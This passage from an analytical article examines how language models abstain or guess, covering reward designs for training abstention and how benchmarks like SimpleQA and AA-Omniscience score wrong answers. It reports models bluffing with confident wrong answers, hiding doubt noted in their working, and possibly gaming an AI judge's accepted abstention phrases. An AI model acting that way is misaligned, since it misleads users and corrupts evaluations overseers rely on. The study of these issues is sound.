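The judge's errors then shrink a real difference of 10 points between two models to 7.6 points, but they don't create a difference where there is none. The problem is more serious if the judge makes more errors on one model's replies than on another's because of their style. Suppose two models both decline 70% of unanswerable questions, but the judge is wrong about 10% of one model's replies and 14% of the other's. Their measured recalls would be 66.0% and 64.4%. Adding more questions wouldn't remove that gap, so a difference of a point or two on AbstentionBench is weak evidence that one model abstains better than another.

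### Training for reasoning made abstention worse

A reasoning model writes out its working before giving a final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions were more accurate on mathematics and science, but their abstention recall was 24% lower on average. Errors by the judge could explain a drop this large only if they differed greatly between the two types of model.

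Recall fell even on mathematics, the reasoning models' strongest subject. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate, but its recall stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. It often wrote in its working that something was missing, then gave a final answer without expressing any doubt. A prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both types of model with little loss of precision.

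Two pairs of models are a small sample, but other groups have found the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* compared reasoning and ordinary versions from six model families, all prompted to abstain if information was missing. Overall, the ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining. The reasoning versions also did worse than 83 people who judged 24 questions of the same kinds. The people had an easier task, since they chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" before writing anything, while the models had to raise the problem themselves.

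The usual explanation is the reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training then makes the better attempts more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version, weights each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model the same incentive to guess that critics see in accuracy rankings, and acts directly on the model's parameters. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem, of which one is a lucky guess, five are wrong and two are abstentions. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the average is 0.125. The lucky guess is 0.875 above the average, while the wrong answers and abstentions are each 0.125 below it. The update therefore makes guesses like the successful one more likely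 and discourages abstaining exactly as much as being wrong. If no attempt succeeds, all the rewards are equal and there is no update, so the model doesn't learn that abstaining would have been better.

Tülu 3 is a better test of this explanation than DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, which can't confirm it because both learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions. Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the earlier stages mostly improved abstention, except when the context lacked a detail, and that reinforcement learning on checkable answers then made abstention worse.

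In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on answerable mathematics problems alone. Its accuracy on difficult mathematics rose only from 72.3% to 72.7%, but its F1 score for recognising problems with missing information fell from 68.6 to 21.4.

### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the question

A model's confidence in its answer is a poor guide to whether the question is answerable, so Wagner looked for a second signal in the model's internal activity just before it began to answer. A simple classifier trained on this activity separated SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 in all five models, far above the AUROC for confidence. Confidence was high for right answers and about equally lower for wrong answers and unanswerable questions, while the classifier's score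 was about equally high for right and wrong answers and low for unanswerable questions.

The training could have produced that grouping, because right and wrong answers to answerable questions had the same label. Wagner therefore trained the classifier again without the questions that the model had answered wrongly, and it still placed them with the answerable questions.

The near-perfect scores are misleading, since the wording of the questions alone gives 0.87 on SelfAware. On false premises from CREPE, where all the questions come from the same forum, wording gives only 0.59, while the classifier scored 0.69 to 0.73 and confidence 0.50 to 0.58. The second signal is still present in this fairer test, but it is much weaker. Confidence can sometimes be useful, though. When Wagner asked one model about invented countries, its confidence separated them from real ones with an AUROC of 0.90.

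Wagner also tested whether using both signals lets a system keep more of its right answers. The test required the system to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and to cut its wrong answers by at least half, with a statistical safety margin. With Llama-3.1-8B, separate cutoffs for the two signals kept 12 of 16 right answers, while a cutoff on confidence alone kept 5. Merging both signals into one score kept 13, so the advantage comes from using the second signal, with or without its own cutoff. The size of that advantage is very uncertain because the test included only 16 right answers.

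### Is the question at fault, or the model?

A user who gets only "I don't know" can't tell whether to supply a missing detail or to try a web search or a stronger system. Ren and colleagues built UA-Bench to test whether models can distinguish these cases. For each of more than 3,500 questions, a model must give an answer, report that the question has no single objective answer ("data uncertain"), or report that the answer is beyond its abilities ("model uncertain"). The faulty questions are SelfAware's unanswerable ones and mathematics problems with missing conditions. The sound ones are olympiad mathematics problems and difficult factual questions, which the model must answer without a search tool. A sound question counts as beyond a model's abilities if the model fails to answer it correctly, so no one has to decide in advance which questions are too hard.

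The table shows two F1 scores for a few of the 18 models. One measures how well a model recognises faulty questions, and the other how well it recognises its own limits.

| Model | Factual: faulty question | Factual: own limits | Mathematics: faulty question | Mathematics: own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
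| Qwen3-235B, ordinary version | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Some models described a question as flawed when they merely lacked the answer. One example was which joke phrase someone had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. The question has a definite answer, but models that couldn't give it often called the question vague or unverifiable. They also made the opposite mistake when a word problem was missing a number, treating the problem as a calculation they couldn't finish.

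The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B never correctly identified its own limits on mathematics. It either gave a wrong answer or attributed the failure to the problem. Reasoning lowered the score for identifying limits on mathematics in all five pairs of Qwen3 models, but raised the score on factual questions in three of them. Reasoning may therefore do the most harm in subjects where training rewarded the model for always finding a solution.

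If a model responds that a sound question is beyond its ability, the test counts this as both a failure to answer and a correct recognition of its limits, even if the model could have solved the problem. A model that gives this response too often can therefore score well on recognising its limits, and only its accuracy will suffer. The scores for faulty factual questions are probably inflated too, because those questions come from SelfAware and their style makes them easy to identify.

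### Rewarding abstention without teaching the model to give up

If rewarding only correct answers discourages abstention, the obvious remedy is to reward abstention less than a right answer but more than a wrong one. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that this is harder than it seems. Their basic scheme gives 1 for a success, c for abstaining and 0 for an error. Setting c = 0.8 creates the same incentives as an error penalty of L = 4.

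The first test used a small program that had to find its way through a maze. It could head for the goal or retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. The program stopped using the safe square when it was worth 0.1, but soon retreated to it every time when it was worth 0.3 or more. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics with c = 0.4, also ended up abstaining on every problem.

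Early in training a model seldom succeeds, so abstaining pays better than trying. Once it abstains almost every time, it produces hardly any successes to learn from, and the updates become too small to change its behaviour. Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, avoids this trap by maximising

(1 − c) log S + c log(1 − E),

where S is the probability that the model succeeds on a problem and E is the probability that it makes an error. The logarithm makes rare successes very valuable. Take a model with c = 0.4 that succeeds 1% of the time and otherwise abstains. Raising its success rate to 2% adds 0.42 to this objective. Going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.012. Under the basic scheme, either improvement is worth 0.006.

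One model with 4 billion parameters was trained at five levels of c, the reward for playing safe. Each level had its own instruction, ranging from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the most cautious instruction (c = 0.8) cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. In the game Minesweeper, caution also improved the success rate. A model trained with c = 0.5 won 77.4% of its games and hit a mine in 6.0%, while one with no reward for playing safe won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%.

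The AIME result is impressive, but the model still guessed more often than its reward justified. With the boldest instruction, 79.1% of its answers were wrong, so its success rate was at most 20.9%, and therefore at most 17.8% with the most cautious one. With 1 point for each success and 0.8 for each abstention, it would score at most 76.4 points on 100 problems, compared with 80 for abstaining on all of them.

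The logarithms help explain this. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability q whenever it tries. If q is below c, the model should always abstain under the basic scheme, but under the new objective it should try with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q). With c = 0.8 and q = 0.5, it should still try 40% of the time. GracefulRL keeps the model from giving up by accepting more errors than the stated reward would justify.

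### Adjusting for how hard each question is

Pan and colleagues' method, TIAR, starts from rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model attempts each question eight times. TIAR then calculates *a*, the share of right answers among the attempts where the model didn't abstain, and adds 1 − 2*a* to the weight of every abstention.

With one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, GRPO gives each abstention a weight of +0.71, which makes abstaining more likely. TIAR raises this to +1.37. With five right answers and one wrong one, GRPO's weight is −0.71 and TIAR's is −1.37. Both methods' weights change sign when half of the answers are right, so TIAR strengthens an adjustment for difficulty that GRPO already makes. Pan and colleagues, however, present TIAR as correcting a scheme that treats all questions as equally difficult.

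Changing the reward for abstaining would be simpler, but on hard questions a higher reward for abstaining raises the group's average reward, so the rare correct answers get less credit. When Pan and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell by 0.76 points and abstention F1 rose by only 0.15. TIAR avoids the problem by changing only the weights of the abstentions.

TIAR's gains over the plain three-way reward are too small to be convincing. TIAR had the higher abstention F1 on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 subsets, but tossing a coin for each subset would produce at least 17 wins about a third of the time. Average accuracy was almost identical, at 72.6% and 72.7%. Pan and colleagues say that TIAR achieves the best F1 in five of six categories, but in their main table, which has one dataset per category, it leads or ties in two categories for Llama and three for Qwen. Each result also comes from a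 single training run. Adding 0.3 times the adjustment did worse than adding either none or half of it, which suggests that chance differences between runs may be as large as the gains.

### Stopping once the gap is clear

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* starts from the observation that reasoning models often notice missing information early and then keep going. In unanswerable problems, the first quarter of the working was usually enough to identify what was missing. Its method, SURE, therefore rewards a model for stopping soon after that point. The reward is

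0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the working, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Another language model finds that sentence. If a model notices the gap in sentence 10, writes 30 more sentences and then abstains, it earns 0.625. If it stops after sentence 12, it earns 0.917.

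A model could also raise this reward by mentioning the gap later, but the four models in the experiment mostly shortened the rest of their working. Abstention recall rose by 17.5 percentage points on average, accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the working became 44% shorter.

Most of the gain in recall probably doesn't come from the extra term. A reward for correctness alone, which also counted justified abstentions as correct, improved recall too and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so justified abstentions could often be rewarded. SURE's clearer advantage is over a simple length penalty, which shortened the working more than SURE did but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

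### Training on one payphone problem

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) used a single training example, a word problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The problem gives the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the earlier rate. Qwen3 reasoning models often detect the omission, then make up a rate and calculate a price.

The method uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, gets the problem along with an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain otherwise. The other copy, the student, gets only the problem. The student writes 32 attempts, and an update moves its probabilities for the next piece of text closer to the teacher's at every step of each attempt. After ten updates, the student tends to behave as if it had received the instruction. The method needs no correct answers or labels, but someone has to choose a suitable problem.

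Li and Gu tested the results on 744 questions, 404 of them unanswerable. They compared the method with giving the original model the instruction directly and with training on a mix of 1,120 answerable and unanswerable problems.

| Model and method | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: declined | Answerable: wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| With the instruction | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
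| Trained on 1,120 problems | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 84.7% | 53.5% | 0.3% |
| With the instruction | 82.6% | 69.6% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 85.3% | 67.1% | 0.3% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 83.8% | 64.1% | 0.3% |

The results for Qwen3-8B were similar to those for Qwen3-4B. For the smallest model, the instruction worked better than training on the payphone problem. For Qwen3-4B, training on the payphone problem scored 11.3 points higher than the instruction on unanswerable questions and 3.2 points lower on answerable ones, so it gives more correct responses only if more than about 22% of questions are unanswerable.

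The missing rate was essential to the payphone problem's effect. When Li and Gu restored the sentence giving the rate and trained on that version, Qwen3-4B declined no more unanswerable questions than before. The problem's subject mattered much less. Five short examples that involved no mathematics, but also gave too little information, raised the share of correct responses from 66.9% to an average of 80.7%. Most of them also made the model wrongly abstain more often than the payphone problem did.

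Training seems to have changed how the model responded to unanswerable questions, not whether it recognised them. The original Qwen3-4B identified the problem in its working on almost four-fifths of the unanswerable questions. It still gave an unsupported answer to 42.7% of those, compared with 4.5% after training. A classifier trained on the original model's internal activity to separate answerable from unanswerable questions worked just as well on the trained model. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' observation that reasoning models express doubt in their working but not in their final answers.

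### Which gains carry over to new kinds of question?

A model may learn to abstain on one kind of question without improving on others, as many systems trained on SQuAD 2.0 did. SURE's results can't show whether this happened, because its training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, AbstentionBench and QuestBench (a set of problems with missing information).

Li and Gu's gains carry over to new subjects. After training on the payphone problem, Qwen3-4B declined 72.5% of the unanswerable questions in a set of graduate-level science problems, nearly three times its original rate. But the history and science questions in the test had been made unanswerable in much the same way as the payphone problem, by removing information. The results don't show that the model would also correct a false premise or admit that a question has no known answer.

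Ren and colleagues offer better evidence that training on one kind of question transfers to another. They trained two Qwen3 models only on mathematics, using ordinary problems, very hard ones and ones with missing conditions. The reward was +1 for a right answer or for correctly identifying the source of the difficulty, 0 for admitting ignorance on an ordinary problem or one with missing conditions, and −1 for anything else. On factual questions, the F1 for recognising the model's own limits rose from 35.6 to 54.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 7.6 to 20.7 for Qwen3-4B, and accuracy did not fall.

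Their training helped less consistently with SelfAware's unanswerable questions, which are about matters of opinion and unsolved problems and are unlike anything in the training data. The F1 for recognising these questions rose from 60.8 to 71.2 for Qwen3-8B but only from 67.6 to 69.0 for Qwen3-4B.

Arora and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on AbstentionBench. Its average F1 rose from 0.472 with a fairly bold instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 0.590. The instruction clearly affected behaviour outside mathematics, but it is less clear whether the model declined the right questions, because a model that declined every question would score 0.667 on any dataset where half the questions are unanswerable.

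TIAR's training set had only 656 factual questions, all with recorded answers, so most of AbstentionBench was new to the trained model. Pan and colleagues compared TIAR with four other training methods but not with the original models, so their results don't show how much any of the training helped on these questions. They also used Llama 3.1 8B to judge abstentions in both training and testing. A model could therefore raise its score by learning which phrases that judge accepts as an abstention, without getting better at recognising when to abstain.

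## How do current benchmarks charge for wrong answers?

SQuAD 2.0 and AbstentionBench include questions that have no answer, so declining to answer can improve a model's score. In several newer benchmarks, nearly all the questions have answers, and wrong answers are counted separately from abstentions. The builders of these benchmarks don't have to prove that an answer is missing, because a model that lacks a fact should decline even if the fact is well documented. Whether declining helps a model's score then depends on how the benchmark combines right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

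### A point off for each error

*CRAG* (2024), short for Comprehensive RAG Benchmark, tests systems that retrieve documents before answering. Meta used it for the 2024 KDD Cup, a data-science competition. A perfect answer earns 1 point, and a useful one with harmless minor errors earns 0.5. A wrong or irrelevant answer loses a point. "I don't know", an empty response and a request for clarification all score 0. The average score over all questions is called truthfulness.

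The error penalty is therefore L = 1, and a system should answer when its chance of a perfect answer is above 50%. If the best it can give is an acceptable answer, its chance of doing so must be above two-thirds, because an acceptable answer earns half as much as a perfect one and the penalty for a wrong answer is the same.

Some of the questions have false premises. *Honest AI* (2024) describes a competition entry that trained small language models to say "I don't know" and came first on false-premise questions in one of the competition's tasks. The paper gives the example of a question about the rap album Taylor Swift made before moving to pop. She made no such album, and the expected answer is "invalid question". That reply earns a point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and naming an album loses a point. This ordering is better than FreshQA's, which scores "I don't know" the same as an invented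 answer. It also discourages needless objections, since a system gains from replying "invalid question" only when the premise is more likely false than true.

CRAG treats clarification requests less sensibly. When a question leaves out a necessary detail, asking for it is often the most useful reply, but CRAG gives that reply the same score as a system crash.

### SimpleQA and the F-score

CRAG tests searching and answering together. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, to test what a model knows without searching. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Paid trainers wrote the questions and kept only those that at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got wrong. A second trainer then answered each question independently,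 and OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed. Wei and colleagues estimate from a further check of 1,000 questions that about 3% are still faulty, for example because reputable sources disagree.

A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Short answers make grading easy, and Wei and colleagues disagreed with only two of the 300 grades they checked. But any doubt the tested model expresses does not affect the grade. "I think it was X, but I'm not sure" counts as correct if X is right and incorrect if X is wrong.

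The main score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets c right, then

F = 2c / (N + A).

This has the same form as the F1 score for Natural Questions, so attempting one more question, with probability p of being right, raises it under the same condition:

p > c / (N + A) = F / 2.

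The table applies this threshold to six of the eight models in the original results and adds the score each would get if it lost a point for every wrong answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Answering pays above | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 | 22% | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | 19% | −22.6 |
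| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | 18% | −7.2 |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 9.4 | 5% | −55.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.6 | 4% | −81.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2 | 4% | −14.5 |

GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku have nearly the same F-score, although GPT-4o mini gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have kept its F-score by guessing on every question it skipped, as long as about one guess in six was right. For every 100 questions in the test, the guesses would have added about 6 right answers and 29 wrong ones.

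Wei and colleagues recognise the problem but understate it. They write that the F-score gives a model a reason to guess whenever it is at least 50% sure, and thank Adam Kalai, first author of the 2026 paper on accuracy and hallucination, for pointing this out. A 50% threshold for guessing would be a minor fault, because a penalty of one point per error sets the same threshold. The F-score's threshold is that high only for a model with a perfect score, and for these models it was between 4% and 22%.

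They also describe subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, which avoids this loophole. With a penalty of 9, a model needs to be right on at least 90% of its attempts to avoid a negative score, and none of the eight models came close. Even with a penalty of 1, all eight would have scored below a program that declined every question. A large penalty also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the answer key. If 3% of the recorded answers are wrong, a model that gives the true answer every time scores 94 out of 100 with a penalty of 1, but only 70 with a penalty of 9.

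The two o1 models, which reason before answering, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that reasoning may help a model recognise when it doesn't know an answer. This may not conflict with the finding that training for reasoning made abstention worse, because those experiments mostly used questions with missing information, while SimpleQA's questions are complete. A model may get better at detecting gaps in its knowledge without getting better at detecting flaws in a question.

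Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes how the research group runs Google's revised version of SimpleQA. Google reports an F-score, but Epoch AI reports plain accuracy and tells models in its prompt that this is "a guessing game" with no penalty for being wrong. The instructions therefore match the score, but the score measures only what a model can recall, not whether it would decline to answer when unsure.

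### How a less accurate model can win

AA-Omniscience penalizes wrong answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025 with about 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, and the firm multiplies the average by 100 to get a score between −100 and 100. For every model, answering therefore raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

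Two invented models show the effect on 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60 | 36 | 4 | 60% | 24 |
| Cautious | 45 | 11 | 44 | 45% | 34 |

The cautious model gives 15 fewer right answers but also 25 fewer wrong ones, so it scores 10 points higher.

When *AA-Omniscience* launched, Claude 4.1 Opus came first, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Only three models scored above 0. The paper suggests that models that have less knowledge but can detect the gaps in it may suit work with search tools, because they can look up what is missing.

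The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of questions a model did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer. Grok 4's rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. If a model has accuracy a and hallucination rate h, both written as fractions, it gives wrong answers to h(1 − a) of all questions, so

net score = 100 × [a − h(1 − a)].

This gives Grok 4 a score of about 0 and GPT-5 about −10, despite their equal accuracy.

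The formula also helps explain how a model improved. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Astra's accuracy at 63% and its net score at 43. By the formula, Sol would have scored about 21. The increase in accuracy alone would have raised Sol's score to only about 29, so most of the gain came from giving fewer wrong answers to questions the model could not get right.

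### The hallucination rates of late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy and revised ambiguous or faulty ones. The table shows results on this version at each model's high or maximum effort setting. The Gemini and Opus figures come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the Fable figures from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures marked "about" and the shares of wrong answers were calculated from the formula.

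| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% to 79% | 59% | 12% to 21% | about 44 to 66 |

The range for GPT-6.2 Astra follows from its accuracy rank, which was second, between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The model would need an accuracy above about 71% to beat Carbon's net score.

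This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are false. Fable 5.2 has a similar rate, but it answered only about 12 questions in 100 wrongly. It left about 9 unanswered and got the rest right.

The hallucination rate alone isn't enough to rank models, because a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. Very small models come close to this. On the leaderboard, LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, lower than Carbon's 11%, and on the older version Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as the lowest, at 1%.

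A model's hallucination rate can rise even when the model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 40, for a rate of 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, it gets 80 right, still gets 10 wrong, and declines 10, so its rate rises to 50%. GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher rate than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which had a rate of 50%, and this effect may explain part of the rise.

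The same model's rate can also vary. Argon's fell from 15% on the old questions to 4% on the new ones. Better questions may account for some of that drop, but GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. The effort setting also matters. Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

The net score avoids most of these problems, but it subtracts as much for an error as it adds for a right answer. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Fable 5.2, Carbon and Argon would be almost level, at 42 to 44. With a penalty of 9, Argon would lead with 29, followed by Carbon with about 17, while Fable would have about −29. These figures hold only if the models would answer the same questions under a harsher penalty, and they might well decline more often if told about it.

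### When two good measures make a bad one

Many readers see these results only through the Intelligence Index, an average of nine evaluations. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate, instead of using the net score.

This combination has odd effects on a strong model. The table shows what happens when one response changes for a model with roughly Fable 5.2's results on 100 questions: 79 right answers, 12 wrong answers and 9 abstentions.

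| Change | Net score | Points towards the index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 10.04 |
| One abstention becomes a right answer | 68 | 10.00 |
| One wrong answer becomes an abstention | 68 | 10.28 |
| One wrong answer becomes a right answer | 69 | 10.25 |

If the model learns the answer to a question it used to decline, its index score falls, because the same 12 errors now make up a larger share of the questions it doesn't get right. Replacing an error with an abstention raises the index slightly more than replacing it with the right answer. Turning an abstention into a right answer lowers the index when 2a + h is greater than 2. That sum is about 2.15 for Fable 5.2, 1.8 for Opus 5.5 and 1.3 for Carbon, so the problem affects only models that are both very accurate and fairly likely to guess rather than decline. The differences are small, but subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer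 would avoid them.

### Asking for a confidence figure

Another approach is to have a model answer every question and say how sure it is. In Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions that experts wrote and checked, models give a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer. Its builders report accuracy and calibration error separately. To calculate the calibration error, they group answers by stated confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then square the gaps, average them with more weight on larger groups, and take the square root.

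Suppose a model states 90% confidence on half of its answers and 50% on the rest, and gets 30% right in both groups. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 60 and 20 points, so the root-mean-square calibration error is about 45 points.

A model that gets 30% of the questions right would have a calibration error of 0 if it assigned 30% confidence to every answer. A model that assigned 90% to its right answers and 10% to its wrong ones would have a calibration error of 10 points, even though its confidence would be far more useful to a reader deciding which answers to trust. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome over individual answers, ranks the two models correctly, giving 0.01 to the second and 0.21 to the first (lower is better).

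Wei and colleagues also asked models for their confidence on SimpleQA. The models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but they consistently overstated it. The researchers then asked each question 100 times. For o1-preview, the share of attempts that produced its most common answer roughly equalled the chance that this answer was right. Repeating questions this way takes a lot of computation just to decide whether to answer, but the result suggests that the model's consistency was a better guide to its reliability than its stated confidence.

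Reported confidence has little effect on rankings when only accuracy counts. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index includes HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of the exam, and scores it on right answers alone, so a wrong guess scores the same as no answer. The company's separate index for decision-making models uses the exam's multiple-choice questions and adds an option to decline.

### What developers publish

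OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with measures of success at tasks, such as 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. It also included a hallucination rate. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), this rate was 4.2% in copies archived on the afternoon of the launch but 2% by 5:20 p.m., and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of the models' performance.

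Artificial Analysis put the same two models at 51% and 92% a few days later. Both sources show a large improvement, but the figures are so far apart that they must measure different things under the same name. A buyer who compared OpenAI's 2% with the 11% that Artificial Analysis reported for Carbon would rank the two models backwards.

Anthropic's system cards include a "net accuracy score". Anthropic reports that, on factual questions without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and had a slightly lower net score. If this score is right answers minus wrong ones, the newer model's extra answers were right a little less than half the time. Mythos 5.1 would have looked better on accuracy alone, but Mythos 5 would be the better choice for anyone for whom a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

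## Do accuracy rankings teach models to guess, and does stating the penalty help?

Most leaderboards rank language models by accuracy, which gives a model nothing for declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues, three of the four from OpenAI, argued that this is a main reason models keep making confident false statements. They compared models to students who bluff in exams. Students learn outside school that admitting uncertainty is often wiser, but developers judge models mostly by exams. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, with an experiment that tested telling the model how its mistakes will be scored as a possible remedy.

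### Why guessing never lowers an accuracy score

Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores 1 and everything else, including any way of saying "I don't know", scores 0. Suppose a question has N possible answers and at least one is correct. Whatever the model believes, the probabilities it assigns to the N answers must add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability of 1/N or more. Giving that answer earns at least 1/N of a point on average, while abstaining earns 0.

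The proof assumes that every abstention scores 0. SQuAD 2.0 has no penalty for errors, but it gives a point for declining an unanswerable question, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

The gain from guessing can be tiny, as when a model guesses a stranger's birthday, but even a small gain can decide a ranking. Kalai and colleagues show this with two of OpenAI's smaller models. They gave both models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, first without a scoring rule and then with an instruction never to abstain.

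| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without a rule, the older o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. With one point deducted for each error, o4-mini would have scored −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8. The instruction to answer reversed the accuracy ranking. GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about 6 more right, so most of its earlier abstentions had avoided wrong answers.

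OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, gives similar figures from another run. In that run, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the newer model (24% to 22%) but answered far more of the questions wrongly (75% to 26%).

### What ten benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues checked how common this kind of grading is by looking at four popular leaderboards in June 2025. HELM Capabilities combined five benchmarks and the Open LLM Leaderboard combined six, with three benchmarks appearing in both. The other two leaderboards each used a single benchmark, SWE-bench (which tests software repair) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten different benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know".

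The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Even there, bluffing can score higher than admitting to not knowing the answer. Under the grading instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

The count of nine out of ten slightly overstates the problem. One of the nine, IFEval, checks whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas, and a model seldom has good reason to decline such a task. The wider HELM project also includes tests in which "unknown" is the right answer, though not on its main leaderboard. But SWE-bench does have the problem, because it scores both "I couldn't fix this" and a faulty repair that looks finished as failures, even though a programmer would usually prefer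 the first.

Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks score answers, because adding another test for hallucinations wouldn't change these incentives much. Their preprint compares hallucination with a model's habit of opening replies with "Certainly". A single test could discourage that habit, because dropping the word hardly affects any other score. But abstaining lowers a model's accuracy on every benchmark that gives no credit for it.

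### Did the rankings cause the guessing?

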